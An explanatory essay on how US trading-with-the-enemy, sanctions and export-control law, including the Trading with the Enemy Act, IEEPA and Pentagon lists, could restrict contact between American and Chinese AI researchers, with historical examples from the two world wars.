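# How Trading-with-the-Enemy and Sanctions Law Could Bar Contact Between US and Chinese AI Researchers

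## Kinds of research contact and the laws that reach them

Trading-with-the-enemy laws and sanctions laws restrict what people in one country may do with the people, companies and institutions of a hostile one. Congress passed the main American wartime statute, the Trading with the Enemy Act (TWEA), in 1917, after the United States entered the First World War. It gave the president control over trade, investment, migration and communication with the enemy, according to *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, 2024), a Congressional Research Service study. In 1977 Congress added the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president who has declared a national emergency restrict foreign transactions without a war. Export controls and research grant conditions add further limits, and China has its own laws on sanctions, secrets and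 technology.

These laws matter for artificial intelligence because the United States and China dominate research in the field and still do some of it together. Rachel Cheung reported in The Wire China in April 2026 that China had overtaken the United States in papers presented at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2025. Joint work is shrinking. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analyzed 1.4 million publications and found that US–Chinese partnership in AI peaked in 2019. Much of the contact that remains is lawful as of December 2026, but a war over Taiwan could make some of it a crime. How much would depend on what the researchers were doing and on what Congress and the president had formally declared.

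### Five kinds of contact

*Conversation* means talk, letters, e-mail, calls, lectures and unofficial meetings in which nobody hands over files, money or work. *Reviewing, editing and publishing* covers what a journal or conference in one country does with a manuscript from an author in the other, including peer review and copy-editing. Both are work done for the author, so they raise legal questions that reading a finished paper does not.

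*Joint research* means that people on both sides plan or carry out a study together, whether or not both are named on the paper. *Sharing code, model weights, data or computing power* means sending a file or giving access to a machine. Weights are the numbers that training produces and that make up a working model. This category includes both public releases and private transfers to one laboratory, though the law often treats them differently.

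*Shared money* covers grants, salaries, fees, prizes, gifts and travel costs, in either direction. This is already an issue. CBS News' *Universities receive millions in funding from foreign entities*, published in July 2026, drew on records of payments to American universities from foreign entities on government watch lists.

A single project usually involves several of the five kinds of contact. Suppose a researcher in Berkeley and another in Shanghai want to test whether a language model deceives its users. Their first calls are conversation, and the experiment is joint research. If the Berkeley laboratory opens an account on its computing cluster for the Shanghai team, it is sharing computing power, and if it pays for a flight to a workshop, it is sharing money. A lawyer would consider each activity separately, because a rule that does not restrict the calls may forbid the account or the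 air ticket.

### Three legal situations

The first situation is today's peace, in which US emergency powers are already in use. Casey and colleagues counted 39 national emergencies under IEEPA still in force in January 2024, some of them decades old. Sanctions under such emergencies apply to some Chinese companies and officials, but none bars dealings with China as a whole.

In an undeclared conflict, American and Chinese forces may be fighting, or China may be blockading Taiwan. The president has declared a national emergency over the crisis and is using IEEPA. If Congress declares war, TWEA's ban on unlicensed trade and communication also applies, because the Act counts only a declared war as war.

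A Chinese blockade or invasion of Taiwan would give a president grounds to declare an emergency and impose sanctions. In *Sanctioning China in a Taiwan Crisis*, Vest and Kratz (2023) found near consensus among the officials and experts they consulted that sanctions would follow an attempt to seize the island by force. If American forces then fought China, Congress could also declare war, though it has not declared war on any country since 1942.

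That record makes an undeclared conflict much more likely than a declared one. It is also harder to plan for, because declaring an emergency does not in itself prohibit anything. The president has to follow it with orders, which might target a dozen generals or the whole Chinese economy. Vest and Kratz estimated that sanctions on China's largest banks would put at least $3 trillion in trade and financial flows at immediate risk. They thought measures on that scale would be politically difficult short of an invasion or a war, and expected governments to look for narrower targets first.

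### Sanctions, export controls and licenses

A sanction is a restriction that a government puts on dealings with a chosen country, organization or person. Sanctions vary widely in strength. Those the G7 countries used against Russia included visa bans, limits on trade in the debt of state-owned companies, and asset freezes. Blocking sanctions, the strongest kind, freeze the target's property and forbid nearly all transactions with it. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, writes and enforces most American sanctions.

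Export controls apply to particular products, programs and technical knowledge, which nobody may send to certain places or people, or for certain uses, without permission. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on civilian and dual-use technology (technology with both civilian and military uses) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and sets out the detailed rules in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An export can take place without anything crossing a border. If a researcher in a California laboratory shows controlled source code to a Chinese colleague there, the laboratory may have made a "deemed export" to China.

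A license is the government's permission to do what a sanction or an export control would otherwise forbid. OFAC issues general licenses, which anyone who meets the terms may use without applying, and specific licenses, which go to one applicant for one purpose. The permission must be in place before the act, so a researcher who shares a controlled file and applies afterwards has still broken the rule, even if the reason for sharing it was good.

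### What it means to be on a list

To hear that a Chinese laboratory is "on a US list" is to learn very little, because the lists have quite different effects.

OFAC's list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs) is the strictest of these lists. Americans must freeze an SDN's property and may not give it funds, goods or services or accept any from it, however harmless. Paying an SDN institute's conference fee or renting it a server would be a violation. In January 2025 OFAC added Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing cybersecurity company, to the list for its role in intrusions into American computer networks.

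Commerce's Entity List restricts exports. A seller or university needs a license to send a listed organization goods, software or technology governed by the EAR, and Commerce usually refuses to grant one. The listing itself does not restrict payments, conversation or work on published material. Commerce added SenseTime, known for its facial-recognition systems, in October 2019. Both Treasury and Commerce also remove names from their lists, so a name in an old announcement still has to be checked against the current list.

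The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, keeps two lists that people easily confuse. One names Chinese military companies under Section 1260H of the defense authorization act for 2021. The June 2026 version, published in the Federal Register as *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), includes Baidu and Alibaba, whose Qwen models researchers use worldwide. As grounds for listing them, the Pentagon cited affiliations with China's industry ministry and the Chinese commission that oversees state-owned assets, but no particular military project by either company.

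The listing imposes no immediate sanctions but bars the 188 listed companies from Pentagon contracts, according to Stan (2026) in *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies*. It also creates risks for government contractors, their vendors, and companies that share a lobbying firm with a listed one, according to Kobes, Townsend and colleagues (2026) in *Department of War Updates Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List*. The list does not make it illegal for an American academic to write a paper with an Alibaba engineer.

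The Pentagon's other list, under Section 1286 of the defense authorization act for 2019, covers universities and research institutes. The July 2026 version includes 130 in China, Russia and Iran. Frontado (2026), in *Pentagon expands blacklist to include China’s top civilian universities*, counted 88 in mainland China and reported that Fudan University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University had been added to the list, which had long included military academies. The list does not include Tsinghua University as a whole, but it does include the university's Center for International Security and Strategy, which has taken part in unofficial US–Chinese talks on AI.

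According to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286*, the Pentagon may not fund fundamental research that a US university conducts in collaboration with a listed institution or with its equipment. The ban also covers the institution's employees. It does not apply to a professor with no Pentagon grant, although the Department of War has advised "strict caution" to researchers generally. Concealing an affiliation when applying for federal money can be an offense in itself, because it makes the disclosure false.

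The July list was still the most recent in October 2026, when the Pentagon reported on its audits of 30 American universities. All 30 had dealt with the ties to listed institutions that the Pentagon identified, according to *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026). Some of the more than 80 termination-related actions were precautionary and concerned entities that were not on the list.

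Mixing up the lists can provoke a backlash, as it did for NeurIPS in March 2026. The conference's organizers published a handbook that linked to a broad government database of sanctioned entities, and so appeared to bar every institution in the database from submitting papers. It included the Chinese AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk and dozens of other Chinese names. Four days later the organizers withdrew the rule and apologized, saying they had meant only a list aimed at drug traffickers and terrorist groups. That description fits the SDN list, though the SDN list now includes many other kinds of target. By then Chinese professional bodies had called for a boycott and withdrawn travel funding. Even after the apology, the China Association for Science and Technology kept to its decision not to count NeurIPS 2026 papers as academic achievements.

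### When a violation becomes a crime

Most violations of sanctions and export rules never lead to a prosecution. Under TWEA, IEEPA and the Export Control Reform Act, a violation is a crime rather than a civil violation only if a person commits it "willfully". The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* sets the same maximum criminal penalty for all three: 20 years in prison, a $1 million fine, or both.

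None of the three penalty sections defines "willfully." In criminal law, the Supreme Court usually reads it to mean that a person knows his conduct is unlawful, even if he doesn't know which statute he is breaking (*Bryan v. United States*, 1998). Suppose two American professors each send a stipend to a Chinese institute that OFAC has blocked. One never thought to check OFAC's list. The other was warned by the university's lawyers and sent the money through a friend in Singapore. Only the second has committed a crime, and a jury could infer from the detour that this professor knew the payment was unlawful. The friend could also be guilty, because IEEPA punishes anyone who willfully conspires in a violation or aids one.

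The first professor could still face a civil penalty under IEEPA. The penalty provision applies to "any person who commits an unlawful act" and contains no requirement of knowledge or intent. Civil liability also requires less proof than a conviction and cannot lead to prison. Intent still affects the amount, since agencies weigh culpability and cooperation when they set a penalty.

The current maximum civil penalties date from January 2025. OFAC's *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025) set them at $111,308 for a TWEA violation and, for an IEEPA violation, $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS's *Penalties* lists the export-control maximum as $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Agencies normally raise these amounts every January, but the White House budget office (OMB) cancelled the 2026 increase because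 a government shutdown left it without the October 2025 price data that the formula needs (*Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*). Agencies continue to use the 2025 amounts, as the law firm Baker McKenzie's *US inflation adjustment for federal civil monetary penalties nixed for 2026* confirms.

Research contact often has no price, in which case the fixed sum applies. In commerce, the transaction value applies instead. BIS imposed a $95 million penalty on Cadence Design Systems, a maker of chip-design software, and reached a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, both over exports to organizations on the Entity List, according to the Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*. Cadence, whose customer was a Chinese military university, the National University of Defense Technology, also agreed to plead guilty to a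 criminal charge, which shows that the same dealings can lead to both civil and criminal liability.

These civil maximums may rise. Congressman Keith Self (2025) introduced a bill to raise the statutory export-control maximum from $300,000 to $1.2 million, or four times the value of the transaction. The U.S. Senate's *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018* (2026), which would also raise those penalties, followed in June 2026.

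BIS can bar a violator from any transaction under the EAR, and a conviction under IEEPA or the export-control statute can bring a ban of up to ten years. For a researcher whose work depends on advanced chips, a ban might do more harm than the fine. Civil penalties under TWEA and the export-control statute require an agency hearing on the record, but IEEPA's penalty section has no such requirement.

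As worded, TWEA's civil penalty covers breaches of a license, order, rule or regulation, but not breaches of the Act itself. A wartime letter that broke only the statute's own ban could therefore be prosecuted as a crime but could not draw a civil penalty. The civil penalty had an exception for news gathering, research and the transmission of information from 1992 until Congress removed the exception in 1996. The government now has ten years to bring a case under either TWEA or IEEPA, so contact during a war could lead to charges long after the fighting stopped.

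The table shows when each body of law would apply to contact with China.

| Law | Today's peace | Undeclared conflict, declared emergency | War declared by Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| TWEA's ban on trade and communication with an enemy | Dormant | Dormant | Active |
| IEEPA sanctions | Active against SDNs and other existing targets | Active as far as new presidential orders extend | Active, alongside TWEA |
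| Export Control Reform Act and EAR | Active | Active; Commerce can tighten the rules | Active; Commerce can tighten the rules |
| Section 1286 ban on Pentagon research funding | Active | Active | Active |
| China's counter-sanctions, secrecy and technology-export laws | Active | Active | Active |

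## What the Trading with the Enemy Act forbids in a declared war

The main bans in the Trading with the Enemy Act take effect without an order from the president. If Congress declared war on China, section 3 of the Act would make it unlawful, without a license, to do business with people living there or to send them a letter. Section 5 would also let the president control property in which foreigners have an interest, but only by issuing orders. How much of a research collaboration would immediately become illegal depends on how the Act defines "war" and "enemy", and on the exact wording of section 3.

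### What counts as a war

Under the Act, as codified in the U.S. Code, a war begins at midnight at the end of the day on which Congress declares war or declares that a state of war exists. Researchers would therefore have a few hours' notice at most. Congress gave enemy firms with American branches thirty days from October 6, 1917, to apply for a license to stay open, but the provision sets no such period for a later war.

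Section 3 forbids dealings with an "enemy", which means someone connected with a nation with which the United States is "at war". The Act does not define "at war", and Section 3 does not mention the beginning of the war. A prosecutor could therefore argue that a naval battle in the Taiwan Strait is a war even if Congress has not declared one.

The Act's history counts against that argument. When Congress revised TWEA in 1977, the House Committee on International Relations' *Trading With the Enemy Act* (1977) explained that every part of the Act except section 5(b) applies only during a war that Congress has declared. The committee wanted section 5(b) to be limited to declared wars again.

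The Congressional Research Service's *Declarations of War and Authorizations for the Use of Military Force* takes a looser view, describing the 1977 law as confining TWEA to times of "declared or undeclared war", so that a state of war could activate the Act without a declaration. But its list of powers that an undeclared war might activate includes only one part of TWEA, section 5(b). The report also concludes that an authorization for the use of military force, the kind of resolution Congress passed before both wars with Iraq, does not activate the Act unless a state of war follows.

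Courts have disagreed about whether similar words in other statutes cover undeclared wars. One court held that the Gulf War of 1990–91 did not put the United States "at war" under a law that extends the time limit for some prosecutions, even though Congress had authorized the fighting. Courts also held that the military could court-martial civilians accompanying its forces only in a war that Congress had declared. Military courts trying soldiers have been more willing to find a "time of war" in undeclared hostilities. Congress later rewrote the time-limit law and the court-martial law to cover some undeclared conflicts, but not section 3 of TWEA. A civilian researcher charged over an e-mail sent during an undeclared war would have a strong defense.

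Congress might never declare war, even in a large conflict. Anderson noted in *Taiwan, War Powers, and Constitutional Crisis* that some earlier presidents seriously doubted whether they could go to war with China without Congress, but that today's executive branch has never conceded that it needs permission to defend Taiwan. Even a Congress that supported the war might authorize force without declaring war, in which case section 3 would not apply.

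If Congress declared war, the bans could outlast the fighting. Under the Act, a war ends when the president proclaims that the two sides have exchanged ratifications of a peace treaty, or on an earlier date the president chooses. Fighting stopped on the Western Front in November 1918, but Congress did not end the state of war with Germany until July 1921. In 1955, a federal appeals court held in *National Savings and Trust Company v. Brownell* that the war power continued while neither Congress nor the president had declared the war over.

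### Who is an enemy

The Act defines an enemy mainly by where a person lives, regardless of loyalty. The definition covers individuals "of any nationality" who reside in the territory of a nation with which the United States is at war. In a war with China, an American who had moved to Beijing to work in a laboratory would therefore be an enemy, while a Chinese citizen living in Boston would not.

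The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ex parte Kumezo Kawato* (1942). Kawato was born in Japan and had lived in the United States since 1905. When the two countries went to war, he was suing for wages and for injuries he had suffered on a fishing vessel. A judge suspended the case because Kawato had become an "enemy alien". The Supreme Court ordered the judge to continue, holding that TWEA was never meant to affect foreigners living in the United States unless the president issued a proclamation.

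The president can proclaim citizens of the enemy nation to be enemies under the Act wherever they live, but cannot do this to American citizens. Woodrow Wilson issued five proclamations in 1918 that named people and partnerships as enemies. In a declared war with China, a president could name one Chinese researcher in Boston or, since the Act allows a "class of individuals", all Chinese citizens in the United States.

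Kawato was interned when the court ruled in his favor. The power to intern foreigners comes from a separate law, the Alien Enemy Act of 1798, which in a declared war covers citizens of the hostile nation aged fourteen and over. A Chinese student in Boston might therefore be free under TWEA to work with American colleagues and still be detained under the 1798 act.

The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Guessefeldt v. McGrath* (1952) that being "resident within" enemy territory implies more than physical presence, though less than a permanent home. The case concerned a German citizen who had lived in Hawaii for more than forty years. He took his family to Germany on vacation in 1938, could not get passage home before his re-entry permit expired, and spent the war there against his will. The Court decided that he was not an enemy. An American caught in Shanghai by a declaration of war during a week-long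 conference would be in a similar position, but one with a three-year post and an apartment there would probably be an enemy.

A company counts as an enemy if it is incorporated in China, or if it is incorporated anywhere else outside the United States and does business in China. According to a Senate report that the Court quoted in *Guessefeldt*, "doing business" means having a branch or agency that actively conducts business there. A Singaporean AI company with a Shanghai office would count as an enemy. An American company with a Beijing laboratory would not, but its employees who live in Beijing would be enemies as individuals, so its US headquarters would need a license to keep directing their work.

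The Act also treats the Chinese government and its officials, agents and agencies as enemies, wherever they live or are based. A Chinese diplomat in Washington would clearly be an enemy. A scholar visiting Stanford while still employed by a state laboratory in Beijing is a harder case, because a court would have to decide whether that job makes the scholar an agent of the government.

The Act counts land that the enemy's forces occupy as enemy territory, so if China captured Taipei in a war over Taiwan, researchers living there would become enemies under the Act, even though the United States might be fighting on their behalf. Residents of Hong Kong and Macau, both part of China's territory, would be enemies from the first day of the war.

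The same bans apply to people who live in a country allied with the enemy. The Act does not define an alliance. North Korea has a defense treaty with China. Russia has a close partnership with China but no comparable treaty, so whether it counts as an ally might be disputed. The president may suspend the bans for an ally of the enemy.

### Business and travel

Section 3(a) forbids any person in the United States to trade with an enemy, if that person knows or has reasonable cause to believe that the other party is an enemy. Besides buying and selling, the Act's definition of trade includes paying a debt, performing "any contract, agreement, or obligation", transmitting or receiving "any form of property", and "any form of business or commercial communication".

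Those words would cover most organized collaboration. A Berkeley laboratory could not pay its Shanghai partner or keep the partner's computing account open under an agreement between them. It also could not finish a study the two had arranged before the war, because completing an agreement counts as trade, as well as making one. A court would likely accept that model weights are property, since companies own and license them, and sending them privately would then be a transfer of property.

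Whether the Act forbids publishing depends on the arrangement. A commercial journal that edits a Shanghai author's manuscript and signs a copyright agreement is making a contract with an enemy. An unpaid reviewer's comments would be harder to describe as business, though the reviewer is helping the journal to conduct it.

Purely scientific talk that involves no payment, property or agreement is not trade, but joint research rarely stays within those limits. Two people who divide up a set of experiments have made an agreement of some kind, and the Act's definition of trade does not require an agreement to be commercial or in writing.

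Using an intermediary would not help, because the ban covers trade done "indirectly" and trade "for the benefit of" an enemy.

Congress meant the Act partly to relax earlier restrictions. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in Kawato's case that American courts had previously treated all commerce with foreigners living in enemy territory as prohibited, and contracts made with them as void, unless Congress and the executive specifically authorized it. The Act allowed some business to continue under license.

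Section 3(b) restricts travel based on citizenship rather than residence. Without a license, nobody may transport a citizen of the enemy nation into or out of the United States. An airline could not fly a Chinese researcher from Boston to a conference in Toronto, even though she is not an enemy under the Act and her American colleagues may work with her freely. An American-registered ship also could not carry her between two foreign ports.

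### Letters, calls and other messages

Section 3(c) contains two bans. One, aimed at couriers, forbids anyone to carry or send a letter or other "tangible form of communication" into or out of the country except in the ordinary mail, no matter who the recipient is. Read literally, it would stop a professor from carrying a colleague's handwritten notes to Canada during a war with China, unless the president had made an exemption.

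Under the other ban, nobody may send or take any communication out of the United States if an enemy is to receive it, directly or indirectly, without first submitting it to the president or a designated official and getting consent. The U.S. Code lists letters, books, maps, plans, pictures, telegrams, wireless messages and any "other form of communication".

Section 3(a) covers "business or commercial" communication, but section 3(c) omits those words, so its natural meaning includes personal and scientific messages. Section 3(c) also binds everyone, so a Chinese student in Boston who is not an enemy herself would need permission to write to her mother in Shanghai.

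Congress wrote these words for mail, cables and early radio, but a court would very likely count an e-mail from Boston to Shanghai as a "form of communication" because it serves the same purpose as a telegram. The ban would apply whether the e-mail contained a training script or a birthday greeting, and whether it was sent directly or through a colleague in Singapore.

The Act probably also forbids an American to speak on a video call with an enemy, though this is a little less certain. Courts often limit a general phrase at the end of a list to things like those before it, and a defendant could argue that everything listed here is a written or recorded message. But the courier ban is limited to "tangible" communications and the ban on messages to an enemy is not, which suggests that Congress meant the second ban to cover intangible communications too. Showing slides on the call would weaken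 the defense further.

The wording fits a paper posted openly online much less well. People in China can read the paper, but the ban applies to communications "intended for" an enemy or due for delivery to one, and a public posting has no particular recipient. The narrower reading, that the sender must have an enemy recipient in mind, suits a clause about letters and telegrams. A prosecutor might try a broader reading against an author who knew that a Shanghai laboratory was waiting for the paper, and would have a much stronger case if the author had also e-mailed the laboratory a link. The government might also treat the public release of a model's weights as a transfer of property for an enemy's benefit under section 3(a).

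Receiving an e-mail from Shanghai without answering it would usually be lawful. The recipient has sent nothing out of the country, and an e-mail is not a tangible item carried into it. An attachment could change that, because trade includes receiving property. If the Shanghai researcher sends a private dataset and the American downloads it for a joint project, section 3(a) may apply even if the American never replies.

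Section 3 would not seem to bar an American from flying to Singapore, carrying no written material, and talking with the Shanghai researcher there. The researcher would still be an enemy, because a short trip does not change residence. But section 3(a) applies to persons "in the United States", and section 3(c) to things that people send or take out of the country. Taking a laptop with slides for the researcher would break section 3(c), as would e-mailing from Boston to arrange the meeting. Paying for the researcher's hotel from Boston would be trade under section 3(a).

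Only a willful violation of the Act is a crime, but the president can also intervene before a violation occurs. If there is reasonable cause to believe that someone is about to violate section 3, the president may order the action postponed for up to ninety days while investigating. Such an order might be used to delay a planned release of model weights, because a later prosecution could not recover them.

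Section 3(d) allows the president to censor mail, cable, radio and "other means of transmission" between the United States and any foreign country the president names. The country need not be an enemy, so messages to Singapore or Canada could also go through a censor. It is a crime to willfully evade the censor, or to use "any code or other device" to conceal a message's meaning from the censor. Today, this could apply to a researcher who chose an encrypted messaging app to keep the censor from reading messages.

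But section 3(d), though still on the books, may no longer have any effect, because it applies "during the present war" and Congress wrote it in 1917. In December 1941, days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Congress passed a new censorship provision, which suggests that it did not want to rely on the old one. A new law would give a president a firmer legal basis for censoring messages in a war with China.

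### The president's power over foreign property

Section 5(b) gives the president wartime control over foreign exchange, bank transfers and property. Until 1977 presidents could also use it in any national emergency they declared, under wording quoted in *Sardino v. Federal Reserve Bank of New York*, a 1966 federal appeals decision. Harry Truman did so in 1950 to impose sanctions on China during the Korean War, which Congress never declared. The 1977 revision removed the reference to emergencies, so section 5(b) now applies only "during the time of war". Congress let existing embargoes, such as the one on Cuba, continue under the old terms, but a president who wanted new sanctions in an undeclared conflict would have to use IEEPA.

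Section 5(b) is broader than section 3 in two ways. It covers property in which "any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest", so the foreigner could be Chinese, French or Japanese and could live in Boston. It also applies to anyone subject to American jurisdiction, so an order under it could restrict an American's deal in Singapore. Even a small foreign share in the property is enough. If a Stanford laboratory and a Chinese university jointly owned a dataset, the president could freeze it, forbid the laboratory to use it, or have the government take ownership.

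The House Committee on International Relations listed four powers in section 5(b) that the new IEEPA would not include: taking title to foreign property, regulating purely domestic transactions, controlling gold and bullion, and seizing records. The power to seize records might matter most to a university. The president can demand contracts, letters and other papers connected with foreign property, and can seize them if national security requires it. In 2001 Congress amended IEEPA to give the president a limited power to confiscate the property of those involved in hostilities or attacks against the United States.

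In *Guessefeldt*, the U.S. Supreme Court explained that the government may seize more property under section 5 than it can keep, because an owner who is not an enemy can sue to recover it. If the government took the savings of a Chinese professor in Boston, the professor could sue to get them back, unless the president had proclaimed the professor an enemy.

### Whether the exemption for publications applies to section 3

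Congress limited these powers in 1988 by adding an exemption for informational materials to TWEA, in section 5(b)(4), which it widened in 1994. Under the exemption, the authority "granted to the President by this section" does not include power to regulate or prohibit the import or export of information or informational materials, in any format. Even in a declared war, then, the president could not use section 5(b) to stop an American library from buying Chinese journals or to block the export of American papers to China.

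The limit applies to authority that section 5 grants, but the ban on sending a book or a paper to an enemy is in section 3. Congress imposed that ban itself, and it takes effect without any presidential action. A professor in Boston who e-mailed a published article to Shanghai during a declared war would break section 3(c), even though the president could not have forbidden the same e-mail under section 5(b).

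This reading of the text is not settled law. No court appears to have decided whether the exemption affects section 3, and courts have had little occasion to, since Congress last declared war 46 years before it created the exemption. In *Kalantari v. Nitv Inc Tv*, a 2003 case about the matching exemption in IEEPA, a federal appeals court described that exemption as a limit on the president's authority. That description fits the narrow reading, though the court was not considering TWEA.

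The strongest textual argument on the other side comes from the 1994 amendment. The notes in the U.S. Code show that the exemption originally limited only the authority granted "in this subsection", meaning section 5(b). Congress changed the phrase to "by this section", which also covers section 5(a), which lets the president make rules for carrying out the whole Act. A defendant could argue that the president may no longer use that power to enforce section 3 against publications. The government would reply that section 3(c) has its own ban and provision for presidential rules, and that Congress changed neither.

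A defendant could also cite the 1994 amendment, which was headed "Free Trade in Ideas". According to the text in *OFAC exemptions ieepa Legislative History Berman Amendment*, it opened with Congress's view that the president should not restrict informational or educational exchanges with any other country. Such statements are not binding, and this one was addressed to the president, but it could still influence a judge who was reluctant to jail a professor for sending a published article. In *Guessefeldt*, the Court read another section of TWEA narrowly, partly to avoid difficult constitutional questions, and a court could do the same with section 3(c).

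Private messages have even less protection, because TWEA has no exemption for personal communication. In 1977 the House committee deliberately kept personal communications out of IEEPA's reach and warned that banning the exchange of printed matter could violate the First Amendment, but it did not change section 3 of TWEA. The committee seems to have accepted stricter rules for a declared war than for an emergency. If so, a friendly note to a colleague in Shanghai, with nothing of value attached, would remain lawful under IEEPA sanctions but would need a license once Congress had declared war.

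## How the Act treated scientists, journals and mail, 1917–1971

The Trading with the Enemy Act was in force in both world wars, when US officials cut off private contact with German scientists while putting German research to American use. From 1950 to 1971 the government also used section 5(b) of the Act against China, without a declared war.

### Journals and patents in the First World War

Within a week of signing the Act in October 1917, Woodrow Wilson divided the power to grant licenses among several agencies. The War Trade Board licensed trade with the enemy, a Censorship Board oversaw foreign mail and cables, and the Federal Trade Commission licensed American firms to use German patents. A chemist who wanted to keep subscribing to a Berlin journal would presumably have needed the War Trade Board's permission.

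Scientists everywhere relied on German journals at the time. *Problems of German Periodicals* (Downs, 1947) reports that American researchers had to do without them for part of the war and felt the loss keenly. The Act was one cause, but the British naval blockade had already been disrupting shipments from Germany before the United States entered the war.

The government made much more use of German patents. It seized about 12,000 of them, according to White's *U.S. Alien Property Custodian patent documents* (2007). One of the most important covered Salvarsan, then the best treatment for syphilis, and the seizure allowed American firms to make the drug under license.

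Officials first promised to hold enemy property in trust and return it after the war. Coates described in *The Secret Life of Statutes* how that promise failed. From March 1918, Congress let the Alien Property Custodian, who was in charge of seized assets, sell them, and a week before the armistice it extended this power to patents. In April 1919 the Custodian, Francis Garvan, sold 4,500 chemical patents for $250,000 to the Chemical Foundation, a new body that he also led as president. Estimates of the patents' value ran as high as $8 million. The Foundation licensed them to American companies. In 1921 Congress kept the rest of the seized property.

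### Letters and calls under General Ruling No. 11

On March 18, 1942, three months after Congress declared war on Japan, Germany and Italy, the Treasury issued General Ruling No. 11, on trade and communication with the enemy. The Office of Censorship issued a companion ruling on mail and cables the same day. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Circular No. 2399* (1942) reprinted both, with a press release explaining them.

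The Treasury replaced the Act's term "enemy" with "enemy national", which covered the Axis governments and their agents anywhere in the world, everyone in enemy territory, and anyone on a published blacklist. Enemy territory included occupied land, so a physicist in Paris or Japanese-occupied Shanghai had the same status as one in Berlin, but a physicist in the unoccupied south of France did not.

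Without a license, nobody could send an enemy national a letter, telegram, telephone message "or other communication of any nature whatsoever". The ban also covered messages from enemy nationals, which section 3(c) of the Act mostly does not. If the Treasury issued a ban with the same wording during a war with China, it would be fairly clear that an American could not lawfully join a video call with a colleague in Shanghai without a license.

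A letter to an enemy national needed a license from the Office of Censorship. If it was an integral part of a commercial transaction, it needed one from the Treasury as well. A chemist writing to a Berlin colleague about an experiment therefore needed only the Office of Censorship's license. That requirement supports the broad reading of section 3(c), under which the Act restricts even messages unrelated to business. Families could send messages of up to 25 words to enemy territory through the Red Cross, but these were for personal news.

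The 1942 rules were looser than the statute for contact with everyone else. Americans could write or cable to anyone abroad who was not an enemy national, as long as they accepted censorship. They could also deal freely with a Latin American firm unless it was on the blacklist or was known to be acting for the Axis or a blacklisted firm. The Act itself defined any foreign firm doing business in Germany as an enemy, and officials conceded that an American usually could not know which firms did. The press release also stressed that people could still deal with German and Italian citizens living in the United States.

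Under a similar policy in a war with China, it would be lawful to work with a Singaporean AI company that had a Shanghai office, unless the US government blacklisted the company or the company was acting for someone who was off limits. The Shanghai office itself would still be off limits.

The Treasury achieved this by licensing everything that section 3(a) forbids, except what its own rules under section 5(b) also forbade. In effect, it replaced Congress's ban on trade with a narrower one of its own. The 1988 exemption for informational materials now limits the president's powers under section 5, so if a future Treasury copied the 1942 approach, buying a journal from Shanghai might be lawful even in a declared war. Sending one there would probably still require consent under section 3(c).

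Breaking these rules was a crime, but prosecutors do not appear to have charged any scientist during either world war for writing to a colleague or obtaining a journal. This may be partly because censors could stop a letter without taking its author to court.

### How German science reached American laboratories

American purchases of German journals collapsed before the United States entered the Second World War. *Effects of Copyrights on Science* (Biasi and Moser, 2016) reports that the country spent $1.5 million on foreign books and journals in 1939, most of them by German scientists. Libraries continued to order from Germany, directly or through neutral countries. But by mid-1941 the State Department had prohibited money transfers to Germany, and the German government had forbidden publishers to ship anything that customers had not already paid for. These payment rules made it almost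 impossible to buy German journals, even without a law banning the journals themselves.

The US government then became the main buyer. The Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the wartime intelligence agency, sent agents to neutral cities, including Lisbon and Stockholm. They behaved "like bookworms", the historian Kathy Peiss told The Pennsylvania Gazette, collecting newspapers, scientific journals and industrial manuals from bookshops, publishers and academics. A government committee and a separate group run by librarians copied German journals onto microfilm and distributed the copies in the United States. *Scientific information in wartime* (Richards, 1994) reports that the OSS also supplied copies for a government program that reprinted current German journals.

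Germans owned the rights needed to reprint German works, so the US government took those rights. In 1942 Franklin Roosevelt created a new Office of Alien Property Custodian, which could "vest" foreign property, or take ownership of it. By June 1943 the office had taken the foreign copyright interests in about 72,000 works, according to its *Annual report for the period March 11, 1942, to June 30, 1943*. It had authorized microfilm copies of about 500 enemy scientific books and periodicals and had also licensed reprints of more than 250 volumes. A committee representing learned societies, libraries and federal agencies helped choose them.

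The reprinted books included van der Waerden's *Moderne Algebra* and a textbook of mathematical physics by Richard Courant and David Hilbert. Courant had left Germany after the Nazis came to power and was teaching in New York. The Alien Property Custodian Office had a separate program for journals. Its *Periodical republication program, list 3-5* (1944) was marked confidential, perhaps because it would have shown which German journals were still reaching the United States.

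American publishers bid for six-month licenses and printed exact copies in German, which most American scientists could read. One company, J.W. Edwards, issued 700 scientific books and 140 journals in 1943, most of them under the Custodian's licenses. It sold Beilstein's handbook of organic chemistry for $400 a set, compared with $2,000 from the German publisher.

Biasi and Moser found that citations to the reprinted chemistry and mathematics books rose 149 percent relative to citations to Swiss books in the same fields. The Custodian could not license the Swiss books. Publishers chose which books to reprint, so part of the increase may reflect their skill in picking useful ones. To test this, Biasi and Moser compared citations to the same books in English-language publications and in publications in other languages. Citations in English-language publications rose 80 percent more, which suggests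 that the cheap American editions contributed to the increase.

The Custodian collected royalties on the reprints, supposedly for the original owners. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyrights Divested Under Recent Amendments to the Trading with the Enemy Act* explained that Congress returned most of the copyrights, effective January 21, 1963, but did not return the royalties or pay compensation.

The Custodian also took about 36,000 patents and 5,000 patent applications from people and companies in Axis and Axis-controlled countries. Any American firm could use an enemy's patent without paying, unless an American already held exclusive rights to it. Owners in occupied countries such as France received better terms, including, once the war ended, a reasonable royalty on newly licensed patents. If China occupied Taiwan, a future custodian might likewise treat a Taipei university's patent better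 than a Beijing company's.

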